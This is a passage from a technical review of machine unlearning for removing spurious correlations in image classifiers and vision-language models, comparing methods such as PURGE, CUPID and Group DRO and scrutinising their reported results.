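A forget set can do harm even when unlearning works perfectly. In *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) deleted half of the images in one group and retrained the network on the rest. The retrained network had never been trained on the deleted images, so a flaw in an unlearning loss could not explain the results. The table shows test accuracy for the group that lost images.

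| Dataset | Group | Original | Retrained | Retrained with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond men | 40.6% | 34.4% | 41.3% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56.6% | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| FairFace | African Americans aged 20–29 | 71.2% | 58.7% | 69.6% |

Accuracy over the whole test set hardly changed. It stayed at 95.9% on CelebA and fell by 1.2 points on Waterbirds and 0.7 on FairFace.

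The loss also depends on how many images the group started with. De Min and colleagues removed increasing shares of two CelebA groups at once. When the share of blond men in the data fell from 0.8% to 0.1%, accuracy on them dropped by about 20 points. The share of women without blond hair fell from 44% to 7%, but accuracy on them fell only mildly.

Reweighting compensates by showing the group's remaining images more often. Each image's weight is the group's original size divided by its remaining size, so halving a group doubles the weight of every image left in it. This can restore the group's influence on training, but not the variety of the deleted photographs. Reweighting recovered all of the loss on CelebA and most of it on FairFace, but less than a third on Waterbirds. Only 28 of the 56 waterbirds on land were left in that dataset, and De Min and colleagues think the network overfitted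 to them.

Faster unlearning methods can do more damage than retraining. On Waterbirds, SalUn lowered the group's accuracy to 39.3% and SCRUB to 41.7%. De Min and colleagues propose a method that trains the model so that the features of forget images contain less information about their group. Combined with reweighting, it scored 53.7% on Waterbirds, 41.3% on CelebA and 70.3% on FairFace.

Their results apply most directly to removing a background rule by deleting images, because such a forget set comes mostly from one or two groups by design. PURGE's forget set is just as uneven, although the method leaves the original images of boats at sea in the training data. Evaluations of PURGE should therefore also report accuracy separately for the group most at risk.

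### What PURGE lost

In the PURGE paper, the damage is clearest on AMBER, which has separate questions about whether objects exist, what attributes they have and how they relate to one another. The score for each question type is F1, which combines precision and recall.

| LLaVA-1.6-7B on AMBER | Existence | Attributes | Relations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95.1 | 81.5 | 69.6 | 87.0 |
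| PURGE-D with NPO | 93.5 | 87.4 | 57.2 | 90.2 |
| PURGE-H with NPO | 95.5 | 88.7 | 72.1 | 90.8 |
| PURGE-M with NPO | 96.8 | 90.0 | 78.4 | 93.2 |

PURGE-D lowered LLaVA's relation score by 12.4 points while raising its overall score. This may be because PURGE-D cuts objects out of their surroundings, so its retain images can't show how a boat relates to a dock or a person. However, the same split raised the relation score from 70.8 to 77.6 for Qwen3-VL and from 69.2 to 72.7 for Qwen3.5, so it doesn't always cause this damage. In a smaller experiment with three random seeds, LLaVA's overall AMBER accuracy under PURGE-D varied by only a few tenths of a point, so chance seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, although the score for one type of question can vary more than the overall score.

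For PURGE-M with NPO, the developers also compared LLaVA's answers question by question. This is a better test for lost abilities than net accuracy, which can rise even if unlearning makes many correct answers wrong, as long as it corrects more wrong ones.

| Test | Questions | Right before | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SpuBench | 2,400 | 1,433 | 464 | 18 | 1.3% |
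| POPE subset | 4,000 | 2,896 | 940 | 12 | 0.4% |
| AMBER subset | 4,000 | 1,944 | 1,342 | 14 | 0.7% |

The paper divides the number of lost answers by the total number of questions, which gives 0.75% for MM-SpuBench. Dividing by the number of answers that were correct before unlearning is more informative, because only those could be lost. The losses are small either way, which is the best evidence that PURGE-M left most of the model's useful knowledge intact. The AMBER result seems less reliable, because LLaVA starts at 48.6% accuracy on that subset, which is hard to reconcile with its F1 of 87.0 on the full benchmark.

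The developers did this comparison only for PURGE-M on LLaVA. They didn't do it for PURGE-D, where LLaVA lost so much on relations.

A small total can also hide a large loss on the images that need context. If 100 of the 4,000 POPE questions concerned objects too faint to recognise without their surroundings, and all 12 lost answers were among them, the model would have lost up to 12% of its ability on those questions. According to the paper, the lost answers mainly involve small, distant, hidden or ambiguous objects, as one would expect if the background had been helping. But the model got the paper's examples (a spoon, a bird, a snowboard and a baseball glove) wrong both before and after unlearning, so they are not evidence of what unlearning removed.

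MM-SpuBench is also poorly suited to detecting this loss, because it selects images in which the context misleads. Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. If the probability of "yes" for a distant boat falls from 95% to 55%, the answer still counts as right, although a slightly hazier photograph might now change it. The YY images would provide a better test if someone sorted them by object size and compared the probabilities before and after unlearning. The rise from 60% to 83% on these images is an average over objects of every size.

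## When does the intended target survive unlearning?

Unlearning can leave its intended target in place. Kwon and colleagues studied the reverse of the empty-lakes problem, with the bird as the target. A network has to forget a whole class, such as waterbirds, when almost every training image of that class has the same kind of background. The researchers argue that standard methods weaken the link between background and label but leave much of the class intact.

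The experiments used classifiers trained on Waterbirds and two other biased datasets. BAR links people's actions to places, and Biased NICO++ links animals to surroundings, such as cows to grass. The forget set was every training image of one randomly chosen class, and each unlearning method ran for a single pass.

### Did the background go, or the bird?

During gradient ascent, the loss rose much higher on conflicting images of the forgotten class than on aligned ones. Kwon and colleagues conclude that aligned images are easy to learn but hard to forget. However, the network fitted the conflicting images poorly to begin with, so their high loss may partly reflect that poor fit rather than forgetting.

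The loss on conflicting images then fell sharply, and accuracy on them ended up higher than before unlearning, even though the method tries to make the network fail on the whole class. This would make sense if ascent weakened the background rule, which had been giving the wrong answer for these images. Kwon and colleagues also found evidence for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the background from the frozen network's internal features. The probe did significantly worse after unlearning, but it doesn't test whether the features of the bird survived.

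The accuracy figures fit the paper's account less well. The table covers Waterbirds test images of the forgotten class, so lower accuracy means more forgetting. Half of the images are aligned and half are conflicting. The paper reports the higher of the two group accuracies and the gap between them, and subtracting the gap gives the lower accuracy.

| Method | Whole class | Higher group | Lower group | Gap |
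|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 23.5% | 45.2% | 1.8% | 43.4 |
| SalUn | 15.1% | 27.7% | 2.4% | 25.3 |
| Random relabelling | 9.3% | 18.7% | 0.0% | 18.7 |
| DELETE | 8.7% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 17.5 |
| CUPID (their method) | 6.0% | 12.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |

After gradient ascent, the network's accuracy on the birds differs by 43 points between the two kinds of background. The accuracies would be about equal if gradient ascent had erased the background association and left the class. The paper doesn't identify the group with 45%, but the results on the training images suggest it is probably the aligned one. On those images, gradient ascent left 36.4% accuracy in one group, 7.2% in the other and 35.0% overall. Because the overall figure is so close to 36.4%, that group must contain about 95% of the images, which makes it the aligned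 one. The same calculation shows that the group with higher accuracy is also the aligned one for BAR (58.9% aligned, 2.3% conflicting) and NICO++ (22.4% and 7.3%).

After unlearning, the networks therefore recognised the class mostly on its usual background. The background association may still have weakened a great deal. The paper doesn't list the original accuracies, but if the original network had recognised all the aligned training images and 5% of the conflicting ones, the gap between the two accuracies on Waterbirds would have shrunk from 95 points to 29. The paper's heat maps, which mark the image regions that most affect the answer, also show that many standard methods left networks responding to the background.

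Kwon and colleagues describe all three training sets as 99.5% aligned. By this calculation, the figures for BAR and NICO++ match that description, but those for Waterbirds imply 95%, the share in the original dataset. The paper also describes all three test sets as evenly split, but only the Waterbirds results fit an even split. The gradient-ascent results on BAR and NICO++ imply that about 99.5% of the test images are aligned.

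### How CUPID splits the forget set

CUPID tries to find the images that the network recognises by the object, without using background labels. It relies on sharpness, which is how much the loss on an image rises when the network's weights change slightly.

1. For each image in the forget set, move the weights a small fixed distance (0.001) in the direction that raises its loss fastest, and record the rise.
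2. Put the 5% of images with the largest rises in a "causal" set, and the rest in a "bias" set.
3. For each weight, multiply half its square by the average curvature of the loss on the causal set. This estimates how much the loss would rise if the weight were set to zero. Assign the top half of the weights to the causal pathway and the others to the bias pathway.
4. Compute the average gradient over the whole forget set, and split it into a part that points along the causal set's gradient and a part at right angles to it.
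5. Use the first part to update the causal pathway, with more force for sharper images, and the second part to update the bias pathway.

For such a small step, the loss rises by roughly the step size times the length of the gradient. The gradient is close to zero when the network is confident and right, so the split mostly ranks images by how poorly the network fits them. On a heavily biased dataset, conflicting images tend to rank highest, but so do aligned images that are hard for other reasons, such as those where the bird is half hidden.

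At the stated bias, the causal set can't contain only conflicting images. Among 1,000 images of a class that is 99.5% aligned, only 5 are conflicting, while the top 5% contains 50 images, so at least 45 of those are aligned. Kwon and colleagues nevertheless got their best results at 5%, rather than with a smaller and purer set. They hypothesize that the extra aligned images stabilize the gradient, which would otherwise depend on a handful of unusual photographs. This seems plausible, since an average over five images is very noisy. A label-free split may therefore be useful even when most images in the causal set are aligned, as long as conflicting images are much more common there than in the forget set as a whole.

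The weighting in step 5 matters a lot. Without it, the model kept 17.8% accuracy on the forgotten Waterbirds class, more than it kept after random relabelling. Other parts of the ablation are hard to trust. With only the sharpness split added to gradient ascent, the paper reports 20.4% accuracy for the whole class but 14.6% for its better-recognised group, which is impossible because the class average can't exceed the accuracy of its better group.

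CUPID did forget more than the other methods. Its smaller gap on the Waterbirds test is weaker evidence of balanced forgetting, because all the remaining accuracy is in one group, which makes the gap as large as it could be for a class accuracy of 6%. Waterbirds also has only two classes, so a network can "forget" one by always predicting the other, without losing any features of the bird. The larger advantage on BAR, where CUPID left 3.8% accuracy and the next best methods left 30.3%, is better evidence in this respect, despite the doubt about the mix of test images. Dolgova and colleagues showed with transfer tests that even zero accuracy wouldn't prove that the features were gone or matched those of a retrained network.

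### Right answers reached through the background

Splitting images by object and background can also leave a shortcut in place. PURGE-H, the version that sorts images by whether the model answers correctly, retains an image of a boat at sea when the model correctly answers "yes", even if the model only recognised the water.

Such answers could be common. LLaVA answered yes on 60% of the diagnostic images with both object and cue. In another test in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, an untreated model answered yes on 64.8% of images from which inpainting should have removed the object. If both rates held for the same 100 photographs, at least 60 + 64.8 − 100 = 24.8 of them would get a yes both before and after the edit, or 41% of the correct detections. That minimum would fall to 15% if about a quarter of the yes answers on edited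 images were correct detections of objects that inpainting had failed to remove.

An unchanged answer shows that the retained answer didn't depend on the boat. The model may still have used the boat in the original, because the boat and the water may each have been enough to produce that answer.

The other images in training determine whether retaining the original image does harm. In the earlier two-feature model, encouraging "yes" for a boat at sea raises the object weight, the cue weight and the intercept. Suppressing "yes" on the edited copy lowers the cue weight and the intercept. If the model is equally confident about both images, the changes to the cue weight and the intercept cancel and only the object weight rises, as the developer wants. The pair can therefore correct the shortcut even though the original is in the retain set.

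This protection disappears if only the original enters training. The PURGE developers selected about 16,000 samples per method from a pool of about 40,000, and they do not mention keeping pairs together. If they drew the samples at random, only about 40% of the selected originals would have had their edited partner in training. The originals without a partner show boats in their usual surroundings, and PURGE-H does not balance them by cue, so training on them can reinforce the association it is supposed to remove.

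### Removing one cue and leaving the others

PURGE-M avoids this by retaining only images without the chosen cue. But it chooses only one cue per object, from nine candidates. Boats appear with docks, oars and buoys as well as water, so the retained images can still contain other cues for boats.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) traces the worry to Li and colleagues (2023), who found that mitigating one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on another. They called this the Whac-a-Mole effect, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. On *UrbanCars*, a benchmark with both a background shortcut and a co-occurring-object shortcut, the effect can appear as one accuracy gap widening while the other closes.

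Alavi explains the effect with a simple linear model in which each feature adds to the score when it agrees with the label and subtracts the same amount when it disagrees. In one version, the amount is the logarithm of the odds that the feature agrees with the label in training. It is about 2 for a feature that agrees 88% of the time, 3 at 95% and 4 at 98%.

Suppose the boat itself, water and a dock have these values. The table gives the scores for photographs that contain a boat, where a positive score means "yes". Removing a cue means the model stops using it.

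| Cues in the photograph | Neither cue removed | Water removed | Dock removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water and dock | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Water only | 1 | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| Dock only | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Neither | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Removing water makes the model miss boats on open water with no dock in sight. It had recognised them only because the water helped to outweigh the missing dock. The dock's weight hasn't changed, so these errors don't require the model to learn a new shortcut. The lowest score rises from −3 to −1, and Alavi proves that removing more cues can never lower worst-group accuracy in this model. A developer who looked only at worst-group accuracy would miss that the model now misclassifies a group it used to classify correctly.

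Removing only the dock makes every answer right, because the boat then outweighs the one remaining cue. So finding every shortcut isn't always necessary. In this model, it is best to remove the strongest shortcut first, as PURGE-M is designed to do, and stop once the object outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined.

That point can be hard to recognize. Suppose water and a dock each add 2 to the score, and the boat adds 3. In a photograph with all three, changing either cue to its opposite makes it subtract 2 instead, so the score is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 and the answer stays yes. Changing both gives 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, which changes the answer to no. A search that changes one cue at a time and counts changed answers could therefore miss both cues. Alavi instead measures changes in the score, and stops when no edit has more effect than edits known to be irrelevant.

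In simulations with three or five shortcuts, this theory correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise, fall or stay the same in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. Close agreement is expected because those simulations follow the model's own assumptions. Alavi reports the predicted pattern in deep networks too, including some that sorted cats from dogs in images with an added corner patch, colour tint, border and faint grating. When only half the training images in the simulations were edited, the treated shortcuts kept some weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

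Alavi's guarantee for the worst group doesn't carry over directly to PURGE-M, because the guarantee assumes that training makes the cue random, so that it no longer predicts the label. In PURGE-M's two training cells, the cue instead predicts that the object is absent. The harm from overshooting could therefore add to the harm from the cues that remain.

Wrong labels matter more when some cues remain. In Alavi's model, an edit that changes the object but keeps its old label weakens what the network learns about the object. If p is the probability that the object feature agrees with the label and R is the total strength of the remaining cues, the network gets every group right only if the share of such faulty edits stays below (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1), where σ converts log odds into a probability. If the boat contributes log odds of 3 and the only remaining cue, water, contributes 2, the limit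 is (0.953 − 0.881) / 0.905, or about 8%. With no cue left, it rises to 50%. For comparison, a detector found that 9% of PURGE-M's retain images and 8% of its forget images did not match their intended cells, although some of these mismatches were in the cue rather than the object.

It is still unclear how multiple shortcuts interact in large models. *MiMu* (2025), a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, leaves the question to future work, but suggests that adding a weak shortcut to a strong one can make a model rely less on the strong one. This would not happen in Alavi's additive model. The review *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that tests usually check only for known shortcuts, so a model can pass them while using another.

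The PURGE results show no sign, at the level of broad categories, that treating one cue made others worse. On MM-SpuBench, PURGE-M with NPO raised LLaVA's accuracy in all nine categories of misleading context. The gain was 11.9 points for backgrounds, compared with 12.2 on average and 13.6 for shape. Because backgrounds did not gain more than the average, the results suggest that LLaVA got better at answering these questions in general more than that it lost a particular cue. Category averages could also hide a loss on boats without docks. A direct test would measure the cue effect separately for each of the nine candidate cues before and after unlearning.

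### Forget images that never caused the error

A forget set can also target a mistake that the model doesn't make. The untreated model in the PURGE paper reported the missing object in 61.2% of the background-only test images, so it didn't make the mistake in the other 39%. PURGE-D and PURGE-M don't check the model's answers before putting images in their forget sets. At the lower hallucination rates that Hosseini and colleagues measured for LLaVA, about 78% of the images showing only the cue would get no false "yes".

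Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, studied a similar mismatch in language models. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, because it lets researchers control which facts a model has learned. For each of 20 authors, they made three groups of five questions:

- facts that the model had learned and a user asked it to forget
- facts that the model had learned but the user left out of the request
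- facts that the model had never learned but the user included in the request.

They then applied gradient ascent with and without the never-learned facts. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer before unlearning and after 60 steps.

| Questions tested | Before | Forgetting learned facts only | Forgetting never-learned facts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 99.5% | 31.2% | 29.2% |
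| Learned but left out | 99.6% | 62.4% | 38.2% |
| Other authors | 99.5% | 65.8% | 41.2% |

In the first run, the probability for the omitted facts fell by about as much as it did for unrelated authors. Forgetting some facts about a person therefore did not spread to the others, beyond the general damage from unlearning. Adding facts the model had never learned hardly improved forgetting of the requested facts, but it reduced the probability for other authors by another 25 points.

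Kim and colleagues explain this by comparing gradients. A small step of gradient ascent on a forget set changes the loss on any other set by approximately the step size times the inner product of the two sets' gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, both losses rise. Gradients for never-learned facts overlapped with those for retained facts far more than gradients for learned facts did. The model had no specific memory of the never-learned facts to weaken, so the updates changed parts of the model that other answers also used.

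Their remedy is to build the forget set from the model's own output. They prompt the model for all it can produce about a person, break the answers into single facts and ask about missing details. They then drop any fact that the model doesn't repeat consistently. On TOFU, 54% of the resulting questions still concerned facts the model hadn't learned, compared with 91% for simple free recall. In a single diagnostic comparison, the loss on retained facts rose by 0.11 with their forget set and by 3.53 with free recall.

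The comparison with backgrounds is imperfect because invented facts about an author can be independent of one another, while all images of empty lakes share the same cue. Suppressing "yes" on an image where the model already correctly answers "no" could therefore still weaken a cue that causes errors elsewhere. In the two-feature model, this lowers the cue weight, but it also lowers the intercept, which makes the model less likely to report boats in any image. Both gradient ascent and PURGE's version of NPO also make especially large updates when the answer being suppressed is already unlikely. Some of the improvement on empty lakes could therefore come from the model saying "yes" less often in general.

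Sorting by the model's answers reduces this mismatch, but most of LLaVA's false "yes" answers on images with only the cue would probably occur without the cue too. A developer could instead compare the model's probability of "yes" on each image with and without the cue, and choose the images where the difference is largest.

### Finding only part of the problem

The opposite mismatch occurs when a forget set contains real examples of the problem but misses many others. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, examined this for corrupted training data. They assumed the developer could find only a random fraction of the corrupted images, and measured whether unlearning that fraction repaired the model.

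They used two kinds of corruption. In the poisoning test, they turned a few pixels white in the bottom-right corner of some images and labelled those images as one class. The network then learned to give that label whenever the white pixels appeared, so the pixels acted as a deliberately planted shortcut. In the label-confusion test, they took half the images from each of two similar classes, such as maple and oak trees, and swapped their labels.

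Retraining without the identified images did not remove the harm, even when the developer had found 80% of the corrupted images. In most tests, corrupted images made up only 1% of the training data. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that is 500 corrupted images, and deleting 80% of them would leave 100. The retrained network still learned the same shortcut from those 100 images. Retraining is therefore no longer the standard that unlearning should match, since the retain set still contains corrupted images.

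One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the effect of the poisoned images when the developer had identified only 10% of them. It weakens the weights that are unusually important for the forget set, so it can disable a shortcut that the model also uses on the poisoned images that weren't identified. But it significantly reduced overall accuracy and failed completely on label confusion. Detecting a patch of white pixels may depend on a few specialised weights, while telling maples from oaks depends on features that many correct answers need. Recognising water seems closer to telling maples from oaks, since a model needs it for much more than guessing whether there is a boat.

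A later paper, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), takes the same view of retraining and notes that the task becomes harder when a smaller share of the corrupted data has been identified.

Waterbirds shows how this applies to an ordinary correlation. Suppose someone deletes 80% of the 1,057 images of waterbirds on water, leaving 211. Waterbirds would still make up 53% of the birds on water (211 of 395), but only 1.6% of those on land. The background would remain a strong clue to the class but would no longer identify it reliably.

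PURGE doesn't delete the original images or retrain without them, so it may work without finding every photograph that led the model to associate water with boats. A limited number of examples could be enough to change how the model uses the cue. One experiment tested this by training with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the forget set while keeping the retain set fixed. Accuracy on MM-SpuBench rose as more of the forget set was used, but the gains began to level off between 75% and 100%. PURGE-D levelled off early, and PURGE-M did best at every percentage.

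That plateau suggests that more examples of the same kind would add little, but it doesn't show that the forget set covers the whole shortcut. If the set contains only images of calm lakes in daylight, adding more of them won't show whether the model still predicts "boat" from stormy seas or harbours at night. Testing that would require leaving whole types of scene out of the forget set and measuring the cue effect on them after unlearning.

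## Does unlearning do more than ordinary retraining with the same labels?

The labels used to sort images into PURGE's retain and forget sets can also be used for ordinary training. A developer who knows which photographs show a boat and which show water can reweight or balance the photographs, or fine-tune the model on them with correct labels. Unlearning is worth the extra effort only if it works better than these methods or needs less labeled data.

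### PURGE on Waterbirds

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* compares several methods on Waterbirds. All start from CLIP-RN50, a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained CLIP | 44.9% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary training | 54.4% | 93.5% |
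| Group DRO | 73.7% | 83.3% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 77.1% | 81.3% |
| Earlier multimodal method, version 1 | 77.5% | 84.7% |
| Earlier multimodal method, version 2 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| PURGE-D | 75.1% | 83.5% |
| PURGE-H | 79.3% | 86.3% |
| PURGE-M | 79.6% | 90.9% |

"Ordinary training" minimises the average classification error. "Fine-tuned CLIP" continues training CLIP on its original task of matching each picture to a caption, such as "A photo of a waterbird".

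PURGE-D does worse than this plain fine-tuning, and PURGE-M beats fine-tuning by only 2.5 points in worst-group accuracy. The smallest test group has 642 images, so that gap could be as few as 16 images, and the figures come from single runs. The gap in average accuracy is larger, with PURGE-M at 90.9% and fine-tuning at 81.3%. PURGE-M kept pre-trained CLIP's average accuracy while raising its worst-group accuracy by almost 35 points. Every other method that got above 70% on its worst group lost between 4 and 10 points on average.

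However, the comparison probably combines two different experiments. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) introduced the earlier multimodal method in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*. All twelve figures in the comparison's rows without PURGE also appear in their results table, identical to the decimal. According to the PURGE paper, fine-tuning CLIP updated the image encoder and a classification head. Yang and colleagues froze both of CLIP's encoders and trained only the projection layers, which map images and text into a shared space. Such different procedures are unlikely to give the same twelve numbers, so the PURGE developers most likely copied them.

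If so, PURGE had far more weights to adjust than the methods it beat. The PURGE paper also doesn't state its stopping rule, which may differ from the one Yang and colleagues used. They kept the version of each model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images, however low its average accuracy. Their fine-tuned CLIP classified at most 83% of landbirds on land correctly, compared with 93% for pre-trained CLIP. Stopping at another point might have raised average accuracy while slightly lowering worst-group accuracy.

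The averages may not be comparable either. Yang and colleagues weighted the four groups by their shares of the training set, while the PURGE paper describes its figures only as average accuracy on the test set. Without the weighting, pre-trained CLIP would score about 71% instead of 90.8%. If PURGE's figures are unweighted, PURGE-M's average is better than it looks.

The choice of network matters more than any of these differences. With a larger image encoder, ViT-L/14, the same plain fine-tuning reached 89.7% on the worst group and 97.2% on average, while Group DRO reached 90.8% and 94.1%. The PURGE paper reports no Waterbirds results for that encoder, so it is unclear whether PURGE-M's advantage would hold with it.

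### Two missing controls

The PURGE paper compares PURGE on large vision-language models mainly with untreated models. The only outside method in its four-cell comparison ran on versions of CLIP instead. Training on about 16,000 examples of a yes/no question might improve a model's answers to that question regardless of how the images were split, so two more runs are needed.

One comparison is a random split of equal size, which could keep the object labels but ignore the cue, with 8,000 random images of the object to retain and 8,000 without it to forget. If this did as well as PURGE-M, the cue labels and the 17 hours spent making them would have added nothing. If it raised accuracy by the same amount but left a larger cue effect, the PURGE-M split would have reduced the cue effect as intended.

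Training on a split that also ignored the object would encourage and suppress "yes" on the same mix of images, so it should teach the model very little. If it still helped, the gain would probably come from something basic, such as learning to answer in the expected format. This is plausible for models that start out close to guessing.

The PURGE paper tests different forget-set sizes, which is close to a control, but it has no 0% run to show the effect of the retain set alone.

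The other missing run is supervised training on the same images with the correct answers. For PURGE-M, this means training on "yes" for a boat on a trailer and "no" for an empty lake, for the same number of steps. Similar results are likely because gradient ascent, NPO and training on "no" all lower the model's score for "yes" on a forget image. When only two answers are possible, their gradients for that image point in exactly the same direction and differ only in size. Unlearning in a yes/no task is therefore supervised training that weights the forget images unusually. This holds exactly for CLIP with two output classes, and approximately for a large model that almost always answers yes or no.

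If supervised training matched PURGE, the choice of images would explain PURGE's effect, and developers could use the simpler loss. Supervised training might do better, since it pushes hardest on confident hallucinations, where gradient ascent pushes least. If PURGE did better, its weighting would have to help in some way that isn't obvious from the formulas. A further run could use all four cells with correct answers, which removed the cue effect without reversing it in the earlier two-feature model.

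Yang and colleagues found that CLIP often failed to recognise a baby's pacifier in photographs without a baby, and tended to confuse it with a water bottle. Ordinary training on correctly labelled images of pacifiers and water bottles raised worst-group accuracy from 30.8% to 96.2%. Their method, which adds losses designed to separate the class from the cue (here, the baby), also scored 96.2%. These percentages are consistent with 8 and 25 correct answers out of 26, so the test was too small to detect a modest difference between the two approaches.

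The two models did differ in their heat maps. Yang and colleagues scored how well the map for the right class covered the object, compared with the map for the closest wrong class. A score of 0.5 means both cover it equally well. For the worst group of pacifier images, ordinary training scored 0.454 and their method 0.645. On Waterbirds, fine-tuned CLIP scored 0.128 in its worst group, while the two versions of their method scored 0.499 and 0.587 with nearly the same accuracy. Heat maps are an imperfect guide to what a model uses, but these results are a reason to compare models on more than accuracy. The PURGE paper gives no heat maps for its Waterbirds models.

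### Reweighting and last-layer retraining

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Suppose the loss is 0.1 for landbirds on land and 1.5 for waterbirds on land. Those groups make up 73% and 1.2% of the training set, so they contribute 0.073 and 0.018 to the average loss. Ordinary training can therefore lower the average more by improving on landbirds on land, which the model already classifies well. Group DRO puts the weight on waterbirds on land until another group has the highest loss.

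Group DRO also needs strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Without it, a big network can memorise the training set, and then no group has enough loss left to guide the training. On a pretrained ResNet-50, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 86.0% and left average accuracy at about 97%.

LaBonte and colleagues reached 92.4% on the worst group by retraining the last layer on balanced groups. Their result and the 79.6% for PURGE-M come from different networks, so we can't tell from them which method is better.

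Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin (2024), in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations*, provide a comparison under matched conditions. Their method trains two networks side by side on the same images:

1. The "student" trains in the ordinary way and picks up the shortcut.
2. The gradient of the student's output with respect to the image shows which parts of the picture affect its answer.
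3. The "teacher" learns the same task, with a penalty that is lowest when its own gradient map is the exact opposite of the student's.

Despite its name, this method doesn't remove anything from a trained model. It assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real task. The penalty is also lower when the model responds to water in the opposite way than when it ignores water, so the classification loss has to prevent that reversal. The researchers usually applied the method only to the last layer.

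On a pretrained ResNet-50, it reached 89.0% on the worst group, equal to the best earlier result they list for that network. For the matched comparison, they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch under the conditions of an existing benchmark.

| Method, trained from scratch | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.5% ± 5.0 | 82.2% ± 6.4 |
| Group DRO | 50.7% ± 0.7 | 65.1% ± 1.2 |
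| Last-layer retraining | 50.8% ± 1.8 | 63.8% ± 1.1 |
| UnLearning from Experience | 50.7% ± 0.9 | 62.8% ± 1.4 |

The last three methods are effectively tied. But random guessing would score 50% in every group, so they may be tied only because these networks learned too little about birds for any method to help much. The results also depend heavily on pretraining. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 50.7% here, 73.7% on CLIP-RN50, 86.0% on a pretrained ResNet-50 and 90.8% on CLIP's larger encoder.

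### Unlearning with pairs of images

In *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) came closer to unlearning in the usual sense because they started from a trained classifier. Their method uses pairs of examples with the same label but different cues, such as a boat at sea and a similar boat in a driveway. They measure bias as the absolute difference between the model's outputs for each pair, averaged over all pairs. This measure resembles the cue effect but ignores the direction of the difference.

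They then estimate which training images cause the bias, using influence functions. These approximate how the weights would change if one image counted for less, without any retraining. The update replaces the influence of an aligned image a with that of its conflicting partner c:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹ × (gradient of loss on a − gradient of loss on c)

H is the curvature of the training loss, and the correction is summed over the pairs. The term for a raises the loss on the aligned image, which is the forgetting step. The term for c lowers the loss on the conflicting image, which is an ordinary training step towards its correct label. If the model already fits the aligned image well, the gradient on that image is almost zero, so most of the update comes from learning the conflicting image.

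Forgetting can still matter when the model fits its training data poorly. In a test with coloured digits, forgetting the most harmful training images without any partners raised accuracy from 65.2% to 90.7%, and adding the partners raised it to 91.2%. A shorter version, which skips the search through the training data and applies the update to outside pairs, reached 90.4% in 0.06 seconds, compared with about 40 seconds for the full version.

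On CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, with gender as the cue. Chen and colleagues had no photographs of the same person as a man and as a woman, so they paired different people who had the same hair label and similar other attributes.

| Method on CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.4% | 94.9% | – |
| Group DRO | 84.4% | 92.9% | 28,860 s |
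| Fast Model Debiasing | 87.2% | 93.4% | 191 s |

Chen and colleagues' method took three minutes instead of eight hours, but it updated only the last layer, and they didn't compare it with last-layer retraining, which is also fast. The large time saving may therefore have little to do with unlearning.

### Pruning and single-weight editing

Developers can also prune the training set by deleting images that carry the cue, then train again. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal, 2025) uses this kind of retraining as the standard for judging four faster methods, including gradient ascent and Fast Model Debiasing.

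In one experiment, they added a red patch to half of the bird images in CIFAR-10 and used those images as the forget set. Pruning suits this case better than it suits Waterbirds, because the patch appears only in the forget set and the other half of the bird images remain in the retain set.

Aylapuram and colleagues report improvements in demographic parity of up to 95% for a bias in bird photographs towards certain camera distances, 30% for the red patch and 97% for a link between gender and smiling. Demographic parity compares how often a model gives a particular answer for different groups, whether or not the answer is right. A classifier that labelled everyone as smiling would have perfect parity, so these figures mean little without the accuracy, which Aylapuram and colleagues describe as barely reduced.

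One of the four faster methods, SCRUB, trains the model to imitate a "teacher" model on the retain set and to differ from it on the forget set. In the bird and patch experiments, the teacher was the retrained model, which a developer could use directly instead of running SCRUB.

The single-weight method from Hakemi and colleagues, described earlier, avoids retraining the network. They copy the trained network, freeze everything except the last layer, and train that layer to recognise the cue as if it were a class. They then score each connection by how active it is on images with the cue, how strongly it affects the loss on those images, and how specific it is to them.

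The connection with the highest score gets a new weight that makes its set of weights perpendicular to the set's old direction. If the weights are 3, 1 and 2 and the first has the highest score, it becomes −5/3, because 3 × (−5/3) + 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 0. Hakemi and colleagues report worst-group results as good as or better than those of leading methods that act during training. The edit doesn't need labels for the object and background groups, though the copy presumably needs some examples of the cue.

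### When unlearning has a practical advantage

The methods differ most in what a developer must have before starting.

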